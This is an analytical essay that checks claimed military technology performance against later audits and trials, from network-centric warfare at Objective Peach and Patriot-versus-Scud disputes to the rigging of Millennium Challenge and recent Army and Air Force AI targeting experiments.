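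In the American Conservative article, Andrew Bacevich, a historian and retired Army officer, calls the document a hoax that the Pentagon played on itself. He has long criticized these wars, and he concedes that the armed forces had not fully carried out the plan when the wars began. Still, the drafters had promised success in every form of conflict, so an insurgency is a fair test of the plan.

### Objective Peach

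The best-documented test of network-centric warfare is the battle for a bridge over the Euphrates, code-named Objective Peach, about 30 kilometres southwest of Baghdad. Lieutenant Colonel Ernest Marcone's battalion seized it on 2 April 2003. Hundreds of airborne and satellite sensors were watching Iraq, but MIT Technology Review's *How Technology Failed in Iraq* (2004) reports that Marcone had no information about who was defending the bridge.

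That evening Marcone learned from an intercepted message that one Iraqi brigade was coming. Three came, with 25 to 30 tanks, 70 to 80 armoured personnel carriers and between 5,000 and 10,000 soldiers. He had about 1,000 soldiers, 30 tanks and 14 Bradley fighting vehicles. "We got nothing until they slammed into us," he said. His battalion won anyway, with night-vision equipment, artillery, air support and much better training.

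Many other units had the same trouble. Walter Perry of RAND, who studied the campaign, said that headquarters at division level and above had an adequate view of the battle, while front-line commanders all complained that theirs was terrible. The radio relays that carried large files worked only when stationary, but the troops kept advancing. In three cases, Iraqis attacked American vehicles that had stopped to download intelligence about Iraqi positions.

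The official account of the same night is more favorable. In the third volume of the Army War College's *Network Centric Warfare Case Study*, Tisserand describes how Marcone followed the positions of American units on a screen in his tank. The system, Blue Force Tracker, kept working on the move because it used satellites. Marcone expected a second brigade to pass through his position within about four hours. When he saw its symbols take a different road, stop and turn back, he concluded that it would not arrive until morning and moved his companies into defensive positions. The Iraqi attacks began around 8 p.m., and the brigade arrived at 8.45 the next morning. Tisserand credits the tracker with preserving the bridgehead.

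Both accounts rely heavily on Marcone, and they are compatible. The network gave him an excellent picture of his own side and almost no picture of the enemy. Knowing where friendly forces are is a real gain, but a smaller one than Cebrowski and Garstka had promised. It required only that friendly vehicles report their own positions, which is a different problem from finding people who are trying to hide.

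The first volume of *Network Centric Warfare Case Study*, by Cammons, Tisserand and colleagues, reports that the new systems enhanced the combat effectiveness of the American corps. The original hypothesis held that a "robustly networked" force would be "dramatically" more effective, but the team had to remove both adverbs because they could not measure them. Their evidence came from more than fifty interviews and a survey that 539 of 1,875 invited officers completed. They did not compare the corps with similar units that lacked the equipment.

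Cebrowski directed the Pentagon office that sponsored the work, and one of the three reviewers was the general who had commanded the corps. Even so, the team reported that intelligence on the enemy was poorer than expected and that information was not reaching the lowest levels. It also warned that the Iraqis were largely inept and never tried to disrupt the network. These findings deserve more weight than the headline finding because they went against the sponsor's interest.

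In his best reply, Cebrowski pointed out that more than half of the air sorties in 2003 took off without assigned targets, and controllers passed targets to the pilots in flight. Networks helped pilots more than they helped tank crews on a road, because pilots could stay connected and attack from a safe height.

### Two programmes with delivery dates

Future Combat Systems, on which the Army spent at least $19 billion, was an attempt to build a whole force around the network. The 2004 plan required at least 31 million lines of code and more than $100 billion, and the parts were to work together by 2014. The Army intended information to replace armour, so that light vehicles could avoid fire that heavy tanks had to withstand. Stuart Johnson of the National Defense University pointed out at the time that if the network failed, the Army would have small, vulnerable vehicles. Defense Secretary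 Robert Gates cancelled the vehicles in 2009, arguing that their designers had not absorbed the lessons of close combat and roadside bombs in Iraq and Afghanistan. The Army never fielded the force, so nobody knows how the idea would have done in battle, but Objective Peach, where heavy armour made up for missing information, gives reason to doubt it.

The Replicator initiative was more modest, and its outcome is easier to judge. In August 2023 Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks promised that the Pentagon would field thousands of cheap autonomous systems by August 2025, mainly to offset China's advantage in numbers. Two months later the analyst Bill Greenwalt told Congress that the Pentagon's buying system could meet such a timetable only in very limited circumstances. According to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026), a former official said that only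 hundreds had reached the field by the deadline.

Officials were happy with this. Responsible Statecraft recounts that Hegseth spoke of "enormous strides" in June 2025. *Former Replicator-1 chief says 'mission accomplished' amid mass drone fielding deadline* (Maher, 2025) reports that T.S. Allen, who had directed the programme's first phase, said his team had delivered hundreds of drones and put thousands on contract. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the exact number was classified and that supporters now said the programme had succeeded by changing how the Pentagon buys things. That may be true, but it differs from Hicks's forecast and is harder to get wrong.

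By November 2026 the numbers had grown. The Pentagon announced that a new office had delivered more than 25,000 "autonomous and counter-drone systems" to Central Command that year. More than 24,000 of these were for stopping drones, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* (2026). The rest included over 1,300 attack drones and more than 100 uncrewed boats and submarines, so reading the total as a count of attack drones would overstate their number nearly twentyfold. A separate programme plans to buy about 60,000 drones, Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*. Taking the missed deadline as proof that the American military could not buy drones in quantity would therefore have been too pessimistic.

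### Skill, technology and the drone debate

The political scientist Stephen Biddle offers the main theoretical reason to expect such disappointments. In *Military Power* (2004) he argues that how armies use their forces explains the results of battles better than the technology they own. By 1918, armies had learned to survive modern firepower through cover, concealment, dispersion, suppressing fire and close cooperation between infantry, tanks and artillery. Defenders also held positions in depth and kept reserves. Biddle calls this the modern system. New weapons do far more damage to armies that cannot fight this way than to armies that can, so technology widens the gap between skilled and unskilled forces but does not decide fights between skilled ones.

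One of Biddle's cases is the Battle of 73 Easting in 1991, where American cavalry destroyed much of an Iraqi armoured brigade with very few losses. When he reran the battle in a computer simulation, American losses rose sharply if the Iraqis avoided their worst mistakes or if the Americans lacked their technological advantage. The result depends on the simulation being right about battles that never happened, but it fits Objective Peach, where the Iraqis attacked in mass against a better-trained force. An easy victory is therefore weak evidence about a weapon, because an observer cannot tell how much of it was due to the weapon and how much to the enemy's incompetence.

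Drones revived predictions of a revolution in warfare in 2020, when Azerbaijan defeated Armenian forces in Nagorno-Karabakh in 44 days. Azerbaijan published videos of Turkish and Israeli drones destroying tanks and air defences. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama compared the effect of Turkey's drones on land power to that of the battleship *Dreadnought*, which made earlier battleships obsolete. Such videos show that drones can hit their targets, but they leave out the misses, the artillery and the infantry who climbed to the town of Shusha and took it at close quarters shortly before the war ended.

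In *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (International Security, 2022), Antonio Calcara, Andrea Gilli, Mauro Gilli and colleagues used the wars in Libya, Syria and Karabakh to test the popular claims that drones favour the attacker, help weak states against strong ones, and make close combat unnecessary. They rejected all three claims. They argue that drones are part of an old contest between hiding and finding. Air defences and jamming can defeat drones, which also need support from other forces. The losers in these wars had failed to hide, or lacked the sensors and training to find the drones. Their account is persuasive for the large, reusable drones of 2020, which fly high enough for radar to detect and cost too much to throw away.

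The war in Ukraine has since provided evidence for and against both positions. Ukraine's Turkish drones did well in the first weeks of the 2022 invasion, then largely disappeared from the front once Russia organised its air defences, as Calcara and colleagues would have expected. Biddle argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2023 that the war looked much like earlier ones. Ukraine broke through near Kharkiv in 2022, where Russian lines were thin, and failed in the south in 2023 against deep, prepared defences. Heavy tank losses also had precedent, as Germany lost more tanks in 1943 than it had at the start of that year.

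The FPV drone is harder to fit into this pattern. Its operator flies it using its camera, and it usually carries explosives. It costs so little that armies can lose thousands, and shooting it down with missiles is wasteful. In February 2025 Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a London defence think tank, estimated that small drones accounted for 60 to 70% of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment. That share may be somewhat inflated, because drones film their own hits and artillery shells don't. Even half would be a very large change in five years, and it happened while the two armies were learning from each other. The claim that drones favour the attacker still looks wrong, as the front has moved slowly. But the claim that drones have not revolutionized war is much better supported for 2020 than for 2025.

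Connable's earlier book, *Ground Combat* (2025), supports the case for continuity with broader evidence. To avoid relying on impressions, he built a database of more than 400 ground battles, and he found only modest evolution in ground combat between the end of the Second World War and the early 2020s. A large sample helps guard against generalising from one dramatic war, but it is poorly suited to detecting a sudden change at the end of the period, and FPV drones became a mass weapon only around 2023.

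### Kyiv in three days

In early February 2022, General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reportedly told members of Congress that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours of a full Russian invasion. Many outside experts also expected a quick Russian victory. *The Russia-Ukraine War*, by Eliot Cohen and Phillips O'Brien (CSIS, 2024), reviews what prominent analysts had published and calls it an analytic failure.

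Cohen and O'Brien found that analysts had paid close attention to Russia's modernised equipment and written doctrine, and too little to corruption, logistics, training and whether Russian units could do what the doctrine described. Most of the analysts specialised in Russia, and few knew Ukraine's army well. Cohen and O'Brien argue that governments that expected Ukraine to collapse saw little point in sending it heavy weapons. Both men had publicly urged more aid to Ukraine, and they reviewed leading publications rather than scoring a full sample of forecasts, so their work is better evidence of why analysts were wrong than of how many were.

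Analysts in 2022 made the same mistake as Joint Vision 2020, but about another country's army. They saw real equipment and assumed that the army had the skill to use it and that its enemy would not adapt. Krepinevich's warnings about organisation and countermeasures have proved more accurate than his hopes for a single decisive blow. Across the five levels of a claim, forecasters were usually right that a system would exist, often expected it in quantity too early, and were least reliable about how it would affect the result of a war. Like Lin's failed programmes, these are famous cases, so they cannot show how often such predictions fail.

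### Where sceptics were wrong

Doubters also repeatedly make the mistake of treating a weapon's early failures as permanent. The Sparrow, an American radar-guided air-to-air missile, had vacuum tubes and hand-soldered electronics and performed very poorly over Vietnam. The Air Force and Navy persisted, partly because they urgently needed a way to stop Soviet bombers in any weather. By 1991 the missile had solid-state electronics, and Watts describes it as lethal and reliable. Combat data would have supported a sceptic in 1972, who would still have been wrong about how the missile would perform in the next war.

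The pilots who preferred dive-bombing to laser guidance had less excuse, since the laser-guided bombs already worked. In both cases the doubters were judging weapons whose electronics were still improving. Military AI depends on computing that is improving much faster than the Sparrow's circuits did, so a poor result from a trial two or three years ago is weak evidence about the current version. But better electronics did not help Marcone at the bridge in 2003, because the information collected by the best sensors of the time, which were overhead, never reached his tank.

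## Wartime performance claims checked after the war

Enthusiasm for precision weapons in the 1990s owed a lot to reports of how well they had worked against Iraq in 1991. The Pentagon's 1993 review of American forces cited that performance in recommending what to buy. Auditors, physicists and inspectors later checked some of those reports, and others from the Kosovo war of 1999, against evidence that nobody had examined closely at the time. The same armed services now make claims about AI, so it matters how accurate their earlier claims were.

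### Desert Storm, 1991

Members of Congress asked the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office) to examine the Gulf War's 43-day air campaign, partly because they suspected contractors of exaggerating. Its auditors combined the Air Force's record of strikes with wartime damage assessments by the Defense Intelligence Agency, and interviewed more than 100 pilots. They finished a classified version in 1996. The Pentagon then declassified about 85% of the secret material, and GAO published it in *Operation Desert Storm* (1997).

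The Pentagon had told Congress that 80% of the bombs dropped by the F-117, a stealth attack aircraft, hit their targets. Each F-117 filmed its own bombing, and analysts at its base watched the tapes after every night's raids and logged each bomb as a hit or a miss. GAO reviewed the log and found that 535 of the 1,677 recorded hits, about a third, had no usable video or conflicted with other entries, such as a remark that the bomb had struck the wrong bunker. The hit rate would be about 55% if all the doubtful hits were misses and 80% if all were real. GAO thought some were probably real, but it could not rescore every bomb because some tapes were missing, mislabelled or recorded over.

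GAO's better-known figure, 41 to 60%, is the chance that a planned F-117 strike would hit its target. The figure comes from multiplying the 75% of planned strikes on which the aircraft released bombs by hit rates of 55% and 80%. On the other quarter the aircraft dropped nothing, mostly because of bad weather. A planner deciding how many aircraft to send needs this figure, but it doesn't contradict the 80%, which covers only bombs that pilots dropped. GAO's covering letter blurs the difference by calling the 41 to 60% range a bomb hit rate. The Pentagon also blurred it when, commenting on a draft, it took the finding to mean that two in five bombs delivered were on target. It conceded that this "corrects exaggerated information" but still called the result a quantum leap in accuracy.

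Lockheed, which built the F-117, claimed that 30 of them struck 37 important targets on the first night of the 1991 Gulf War and collapsed Iraq's air defences. The log records hits on 21 of the 37. Intelligence analysts assessed 11 of the air defence targets among the 37 and recommended new strikes on eight of them. Another 167 aircraft attacked air defences that night, so nobody can say how much of the damage the F-117s did.

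Texas Instruments advertised its newest guidance kit for laser-guided bombs with the phrase "one target, one bomb". GAO examined 20 single aimpoints that aircraft had attacked with these bombs, such as bunkers, bridges and a radar site. Each had received at least two bombs, with an average of four and a maximum of ten. The Pentagon replied that hardened shelters and bridges typically need more than one bomb even after a direct hit, and GAO agreed. But aircraft can also drop more bombs than a target needs. At Tallil airfield at least seven bombs hit one bunker, though video showed that the third and fourth had done the required damage.

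The Pentagon reported a 98% "launching system success rate" for the Tomahawk cruise missile, apparently because 282 of the 288 missiles launched from ships and submarines went on to cruise flight. The rate did not measure where they landed. In April 1991 the Joint Chiefs of Staff estimated that 85% had hit their targets. The Center for Naval Analyses and the Defense Intelligence Agency later studied photographs of the damage and found that about as many missiles had failed to reach their targets as had hit them. The public version of GAO's report omits the exact hit rate, but some other missiles arrived and landed far from the aimpoint, so the hits can hardly have exceeded half of the 230 missiles that analysts could assess.

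*GAO Launches a Dud* (1996), an editorial in the pro-Air Force Air & Space Forces Magazine, attacked the unclassified summary that GAO had published that July. It quoted Paul Kaminski, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, who complained that GAO had averaged the damage over all strikes between two assessments, which gave the same credit to aircraft that faced strong defences early and to those that came later. This is a fair objection to GAO's comparison of aircraft types, and GAO admitted that it often could not tell which aircraft had done the damage. It doesn't affect the F-117 hit rate, which came from the unit's own log of each bomb.

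The editorial also argued that commanders saved guided bombs for the hardest targets and dropped extra ones as insurance. It put the average at 2.2 guided bombs per target destroyed, against 176 bombs in Vietnam and 9,000 in the Second World War. The insurance argument has some merit, since GAO could not establish how often one bomb would have been enough. The comparison with earlier wars is less certain, because a former Secretary of the Air Force had put the Vietnam figure at 300. But nobody in the dispute denied a large improvement, and GAO accepted that the F-117 may well have been the most accurate bomber of the war.

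### Patriot against Scud

During the same war, Iraq fired modified Scud missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia, and American and Israeli crews tried to stop them with Patriot missiles. About 80 Scuds came down in or near the two countries. Patriot units "engaged" about 44, meaning they launched at least one Patriot at each. On 15 February 1991, President George H. W. Bush told workers at the Patriot factory, "Forty-two Scuds engaged, 41 intercepted!", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *New US House Committee Report Will Say Patriot Missile Failed*.

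The Army's official success rate for Patriot was 96% in March 1991, 69% in May and 59% in April 1992, where it stayed. Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues (1999) report these figures in *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War*. They were members of a panel that the American Physical Society had set up to look into the dispute.

The Army office that ran the Patriot programme did the official studies, with technical help from Raytheon, the missile's maker. In Saudi Arabia, a single engineer investigated about a third of the engagements days or weeks later, often after people had filled in the craters. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992), testimony to Congress that April, found that the Army had assumed a Scud was destroyed unless somebody found warhead damage on the ground. A warhead that fell unnoticed in the desert could count as a Patriot success. The Army put the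 success rate at roughly 70% in Saudi Arabia and 40% in Israel, where teams inspected the damage soon after each attack. Better searching in Israel may explain part of that gap, although the Army has not said whether it used the Israeli data.

In September 1992, GAO's follow-up report of the same title found strong evidence of a kill, such as a disabled Scud with Patriot fragments in it, in four of the 44 engagements, or about 9%. Another 16% had weaker support, such as radar data showing that a Patriot came close. The Patriot may have destroyed other Scuds without leaving strong evidence, so the 9% is not an estimate of how often it worked.

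A flash beside a falling Scud proved only that a Patriot had exploded, though it looked like an interception to people watching in person or on television. A Patriot that failed to find its target blew itself up after a set delay. Its fireball looked about 100 metres wide on video, but it had to explode within roughly five to ten metres of the warhead to destroy it, so the fireball could appear to cover a Scud that the Patriot had missed by a wide margin. The burning fragments that viewers often saw could also appear without a hit. Iraq had lengthened the Scud's fuel tanks and lightened its warhead to double its range, and the altered missile usually broke apart by itself on the way down, with the warhead falling ahead of the debris.

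Lewis and Postol (1993), in *Video Evidence on the Effectiveness of Patriot during the 1991 Gulf War*, used television footage to measure how far Patriots missed Scuds by. Air stops the hot gas from an exploding Patriot within about five metres, so the centre of the fireball stays still and serves as a fixed reference point even if the camera moves. The Scud, falling at about two kilometres per second, travels some 70 metres between frames. Lewis and Postol measured on the screen how far the Scud moved from one frame to the next, and its distance from the fireball's centre in the first frame that showed the explosion. If that distance was at least three times the movement per frame, they called the attempt a clear miss.

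In one attempt over Riyadh on 26 January, the distance between the Patriot's explosion and the Scud was nine times the distance the Scud moved per frame. If the Patriot exploded on or near the Scud's path, it missed by roughly 630 metres. In that case, the camera's angle shortens both distances in the same proportion, so the ratio is reliable even though nobody knows exactly where the camera stood.

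When a fireball covered the Scud, Lewis and Postol followed the leading object down and looked for a flash on the ground, which they took to be the warhead exploding. By 1999 they had scored 27 to 29 of the 44 engagements and found 26 to 28 failures and no destroyed warheads. The Army's 59% success rate implies only 18 failures across all 44. The two results cannot both be right, even if every engagement without usable video was a success.

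*Postol's Video Analysis* (GAO, 1992) collected experts' objections to Postol's method. GAO reported that cameras on test ranges record 120 to 250 frames per second, compared with 30 for television, and that a single camera cannot establish how far a missile missed. Both points are true, but Sullivan and colleagues accepted the method because it only has to show that a miss was too wide to do damage. They did not remeasure the tapes, however, and one of them doubted that the bright leading object was always the warhead. They also noted that Moshe Arens, a former Israeli defence minister, and Dan Shomron, who commanded Israel's forces in the war, had said that the Patriot intercepted at most one Scud over Israel.

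The fullest reply came from Stein, Kantelis and Zimmerman (1999), the first two of whom worked for Raytheon. In *Response to Science & Global Security Article “Technical Debate over Patriot Performance”*, they argued that a Patriot could hardly ever meet Lewis and Postol's criteria for success. An engagement had to show no serious damage on the ground, a fireball covering the Scud, a visible change in the Scud afterwards and no flash on impact. One engagement met all these criteria, and the Scud's unexploded warhead was recovered, but it still counted as a Patriot failure.

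Stein and colleagues accepted eight of the 29 failures as clear, because those Scuds did extensive damage. They argued that a flash on the ground does not prove that a warhead exploded, because unspent fuel or the impact of a heavy, fast-falling object could also produce one, and the videos cannot show the cause. Sullivan and colleagues had reasoned that almost every warhead must have exploded, since the Army reported only four duds. Stein and colleagues replied that the Army used "dud" only for warheads intact enough to identify, and that others had also failed to explode. This seriously weakens the panel's argument about flashes. With only eight certain failures, the Army's 59% is possible again but not proven. The reply also described debris with Patriot parts or holes made by Patriot fragments from two engagements that Lewis and Postol had scored as clear misses. However, the Army never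 published its scores for each engagement, which would have let others check.

### Kosovo, 1999

NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days in 1999 to force its army out of Kosovo. When the campaign ended in June, the Pentagon said that NATO aircraft had hit about 120 Yugoslav tanks. In September General Wesley Clark, NATO's commander, gave a figure of 93, after his staff had checked pilots' reports against evidence such as cockpit video, aerial photographs and inspections on the ground. In May 2000 *Newsweek* reported on a draft by a US Air Force team that had searched Kosovo by helicopter and on foot and found 14 destroyed tanks. According to the magazine, the team found evidence for only 58 of the 744 strikes that NATO had treated as confirmed.

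The Pentagon stood by its figure of 93 destroyed tanks. Officials argued that wrecks were only one source of evidence, and that Yugoslav troops had had time to remove damaged vehicles before the inspectors came. The troops had a motive to hide their losses, and some of the tanks that were hit could have been driven away or repaired. But a tank weighs around 40 tonnes, and moving dozens of wrecks past NATO's reconnaissance aircraft would have been difficult. Yugoslav troops also built decoys, including artillery made from logs on old truck wheels, and a pilot several kilometres up could easily film a hit on one. The number of tanks destroyed was therefore probably well above the 14 found as wrecks and below 93. The public evidence doesn't allow a narrower range.

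Two studies of Iraqi tanks had already shown how much the counting rule matters. The CIA compared aerial photographs and attributed every tank that had not moved during the air campaign to aircraft, including any that had broken down or been abandoned. By that count, aircraft had destroyed 43% of the 2,665 tanks in 12 Iraqi divisions. Army specialists instead examined 163 tanks left on the battlefield. They found 145 hits on 85 of them, and traced only 28 hits to weapons dropped or fired from the air. The results differ mainly because only the Army specialists checked the tanks for holes. They examined only tanks they could reach, however, so their study doesn't give a reliable total either.

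### Audited against claimed performance

The ratios below divide checked performance by claimed performance, so a ratio of 1 means the checked performance matched the claim. The lenient ratios give the claimant the benefit of the doubt, while the strict ones count only what physical evidence or usable records support. For bombs per target, where fewer is better, the ratio is the claimed number divided by the checked one.

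| Claim | Claimed | Lenient check | Ratio | Strict check | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-117 bombs dropped that hit | 80% | 80% | 1.00 | 55% | 0.69 |
| F-117 planned strikes that hit | 80% (for bombs dropped) | 60% | 0.75 | 41% | 0.51 |
| Guided bombs needed per target | 1 | 2.2 | 0.45 | 4 | 0.25 |
| Tomahawks that hit | 85% | About half at most | 0.6 or less | Secret | – |
| Patriot engagements that succeeded | 96% | 59% | 0.61 | 9% | 0.09 |
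| Tanks hit in Kosovo | 120 | 93 | 0.78 | 14 | 0.12 |

The lenient figures for the Patriot and Kosovo come from the claimants' own later reviews, which still cut the original claims by between a fifth and two fifths. The gap between the strict and lenient results depends heavily on record-keeping. The lenient rate is about one and a half times the strict rate for the F-117, which filmed its bombs, but more than six times the strict rate for the Patriot and the Kosovo tanks.

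A forecaster can use these ratios to discount a new claim, but they are not a random sample of wartime claims. People audited these claims because they were famous and somebody with influence doubted them, while modest claims went unchecked. All three cases also come from American or American-led air campaigns of the 1990s, in which the victors controlled most of the evidence. Undercounts attract less attention. GAO found that older aircraft and unguided bombs had contributed more than most people understood, and that the records for the A-10, a cheap attack aircraft, were so confused that it may have flown more missions than it was credited with. A representative sample would probably have a higher average ratio.

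### How the numbers went wrong

The Tomahawk's 98% is the clearest example of counting launches as successes, but the Patriot's electronics encouraged the same mistake. A kill symbol appeared on the operator's screen when a missile's signal cut out at the moment it was due to explode. The programme's chief engineer, quoted by GAO, said the system would record a kill even if the fuse went off at up to six times the distance needed for a likely kill. The claim that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 Iranian targets in a day has a similar weakness, because it counts attacks rather than their effects.

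The Air Force knew that pilots' reports were another source of error. When the video was inconclusive, its analysts credited A-10 pilots with one of every three tanks they claimed, and F-111F pilots with one of every two. But they accepted F-117 pilots' claims in full, including 96 hits with no video. The unit justified this by citing the F-117's superior accuracy, which its hit rate was supposed to measure.

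Often nobody collected the data needed to check a wartime claim. The Army did not routinely run recorders on Patriot control units, apparently because it feared they would cause malfunctions. The Defense Intelligence Agency assessed damage at only 357 of the 862 strategic targets in GAO's analysis, often after several kinds of aircraft had bombed the same target. Sullivan and colleagues recommended that units with new high-technology weapons include technical staff whose only job is to record how the weapons perform, and that a weapon's maker and programme office not be the only ones to evaluate it after a war. In 1994 the Pentagon turned down the American Physical Society's offer to study the Patriot's record using both the videos and the secret data.

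Finally, the definition of success changed during the war. In peacetime training, the F-117 unit treated a bomb that landed more than three feet from its aimpoint as a gross error, and a bomb without video as a miss. During the war it counted any bomb that probably hurt the enemy as a hit, and its log includes a hit about 540 feet from the aimpoint. The F-111F unit counted a strike as a hit if any one of up to four bombs landed on target, so its reported 85%, against 80% for the F-117 on the same 49 targets, is hard to interpret.

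Lewis and Postol also devised their tests after seeing the footage. Their threshold for a clear miss made no difference, because in every filmed attempt either the fireball covered the Scud or the miss was at least three times the distance the Scud moved between frames. Treating a flash on the ground as a live warhead mattered far more. By Stein and colleagues' count, 12 of the 29 verdicts depend mainly on it.

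## What trials and exercises can show

A trial can avoid many of the problems that made the wartime figures unreliable. Its organisers decide in advance what to record, and they can run the same fight with and without the new equipment. But they also choose the opponent, the terrain and the task, so they can measure an effect accurately and still learn little about what the equipment would do in a war.

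### Fighters with and without a data link

In the mid-1990s the US Air Force, at Congress's request, compared F-15 fighters that had a data link called Link 16 with F-15s that had only voice radio. A large radar aircraft, the AWACS, guided both groups. Its controllers could read out about three position reports every ten seconds, and each pilot turned the words into a mental map. With Link 16, a screen in every cockpit showed the aircraft that any friendly radar had detected.

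RAND's *Network-Centric Operations Case Study* (2005), by Daniel Gonzales and colleagues, analysed the results of more than 12,000 sorties that pilots flew as part of their normal training. The fights ranged from two against two to eight against sixteen. The opposing "Red" aircraft had only voice radio, and their capabilities stayed the same throughout. The study measured the kill ratio, the number of Red aircraft "shot down" for each "Blue" one lost.

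| | Voice only | Voice and Link 16 | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 3.10 | 8.11 | 2.6 times |
| Night | 3.62 | 9.40 | 2.6 times |

For every 100 Red aircraft shot down by day, Blue lost about 32 with voice alone and about 12 with the link. RAND's catalogue rounds the gain up to "almost threefold".

The design is strong because the two groups differed in only one piece of equipment. The gain was also almost the same by day and by night. The effective sample is somewhat smaller than 12,000 sorties, since several aircraft take part in each fight. AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, counts hundreds of engagements, which is probably enough for a difference this large.

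Advocates of network-centric warfare cited the trials as "compelling evidence" for the whole chain of effects in their doctrine, in which networks lead to shared information, then self-coordination, then victory. The Air Force had data only for the two ends of the chain, the equipment and the kill ratio. Gonzales and colleagues filled in the steps between by modelling the opening of one typical four-against-four fight and formally interviewing two pilots. They found the results consistent with the doctrine but "not fully conclusive". Their project monitor, John Garstka, had helped write the doctrine.

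Air combat also suits a network unusually well. In the modelled fight the AWACS could see every enemy aircraft, so the only problem was passing the information on. At Objective Peach, Marcone's battalion faced enemies that the sensors had not found, or that they had found but nobody had told him about. RAND chose air combat partly because it was simple, and recommended studying more complex missions next. RAND's 2006 study for the Army estimated the marginal effect of networking from simulated battles, so its estimate depends on the modellers' assumptions about how soldiers behave.

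In 1997 the trials would have justified a confident forecast that F-15s with Link 16 would beat similar opponents more often than F-15s without it, but they gave almost no information about how a networked army would do in Baghdad.

### Millennium Challenge

Joint Forces Command, then the American headquarters for developing new ways for the services to fight together, ran a much larger test in July and August 2002. Millennium Challenge cost $250 million. The command reported that it involved more than 13,500 personnel at 25 locations and combined live forces with computer simulation. The command wanted to assess its own concept of "rapid decisive operations", in which a force with much better information wins quickly by striking the right points in the enemy's system.

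In a war game set in 2007, Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, commanded Red, the forces of a fictional Persian Gulf state. Blue, the American side, sent an ultimatum that expired on 27 July. Van Riper saw that Blue's fleet was already in the Gulf and knew that the United States had announced a policy of pre-emption, so he attacked first, with missiles from several directions at once. Blue expected to intercept Red's communications, but Red sent its most sensitive messages by courier, and its control towers signalled to aircraft with flashing lights.

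OODA Loop, summarising a report from the newsletter *Inside the Pentagon*, puts the target at 16 ships. In *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002*, Van Riper (2002) writes that a retired Navy officer with 30 years' experience judged the damage and found major warships and amphibious ships among the losses. Staff then discovered that the simulation had wrongly prevented Blue from shooting down air-launched missiles. The officer removed every hit by these missiles, and the number of lost ships fell by only one.

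The exercise's controllers nevertheless ruled that Red had destroyed four ships, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. Van Riper wrote that they based the number on the "minimal ships needed to enable Blue JTF [joint task force] to continue the exercise". The rest of the fleet carried on, which is why popular accounts say that the controllers refloated it and restarted the exercise.

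Restrictions on Red had begun earlier. Red could not attack Blue's forces on their way to the Gulf. It also could not start attacks between 9 p.m. and 9 a.m., because Blue lacked the staff to play at night. On 29 July the exercise director began sending orders directly to Red's chief of staff, bypassing Van Riper. Controllers planned to switch off any Red air defences that Blue's strikes had missed along the route of an airborne landing. When Blue could not gather enough force to take four islands, controllers scripted the surrender of two. Blue failed to find Red's commander in the simulation, so from 5 August controllers scripted his location every day until a raid killed him as scheduled on 9 August. They refused Red permission to use chemical weapons. Blue fired 67 more missile-defence interceptors than it could have owned by 2007, even if the first 50 had arrived a year early.

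Some of this had practical reasons. Thousands of real troops had fixed dates for their parts of the exercise, and the controllers' messages show that they adjusted the simulation to keep up with that schedule. Ending the exercise on the first day would have wasted two years of preparation. But War on the Rocks recounts that General William Kernan, the commander of Joint Forces Command, had said on the eve of the exercise that "this is free play" and that the opposing force could win.

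Van Riper was a party to the dispute and had already objected to the command's account of its 2001 exercise. His memo is still fairly convincing, because he quoted the controllers' messages and rated several of the problems as minor. According to Task & Purpose's *The lost lesson of Millennium Challenge 2002*, the command conceded in its own review that it had limited free play to make sure Blue won.

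The command had also defined success so that the concept could not fail. Its analysis plan listed "validation, refinement, modification, and/or revision" of the concept as successes and did not include rejection. An organisation that has already announced its concept as the future will find it hard to plan for that outcome. Red's first strike embarrassed the command, so it deserves more weight than Blue's final victory. But even the first strike does not show how a real fleet would have fared, because the ban on attacks during deployment let Blue's ships begin the exercise inside the Gulf, within Red's range.

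In 2002, the *Army Times* reported Van Riper's charge that the exercise was "rigged," but the Pentagon released part of his memo only in 2024, eleven years after a researcher requested it, according to the National Security Archive (2024).

### Twenty people and two thousand

The Army's Scarlet Dragon exercises are the source of the claim that 20 people using Maven matched work that took 2,000 people in 2003. The XVIII Airborne Corps began the exercises in late 2020 and had run at least ten rounds when Army Times published *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. Staff practise finding targets, checking that they are lawful, ranking them and assigning them to firing units. Each cycle starts with simple simulations and ends with live fire at practice targets.

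The figure comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), a CSET study of how the corps and its contractors built Maven. Probasco's team interviewed current and former members of the corps, Pentagon officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one development exercise. The study doesn't define the performance that the corps matched, which could be targets per hour, minutes per target or accuracy.

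Nobody tested 20 similar soldiers on the same practice targets without Maven. The 2003 targeting cell worked in a real war against an enemy who moved and hid, so its staff of more than 2,000 may have done much that an exercise does not require. The figure of 20 also covers only the people in the targeting cell. It excludes the engineers at the software companies, at least 21 of them, that helped develop the system, which had new versions every 90 days.

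Some of the saving in staff may also have little to do with AI. Before Maven, according to Probasco, the Army units that coordinate fire had no easy access to satellite images and passed requests along by hand. Putting the images and the approval forms in one program would greatly reduce the staff needed, even if its recognition software found nothing. The Army's figure of 1,000 decisions an hour is only a goal.

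### The Air Force's decision experiments

In 2025 the US Air Force began a series of two-week experiments called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Companies write AI tools for one small part of a battle manager's job, and Air Force crews try them in a simulation. In the first experiment, according to ExecutiveGov, crews fought a scenario with their existing tools to set a baseline, then a similar one with the new software. This is a much better comparison than one with a past war, but people usually improve the second time they do a similar problem. Giving half the crews the software first would show how much of the gain came from practice.

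The second experiment, in July 2025, tested software for choosing a weapon for each target. Six companies and an Air Force team took part. Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* gives the official results. The software answered in under ten seconds, produced 30 times as many options as crews working alone, and was about as accurate as people. Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour.

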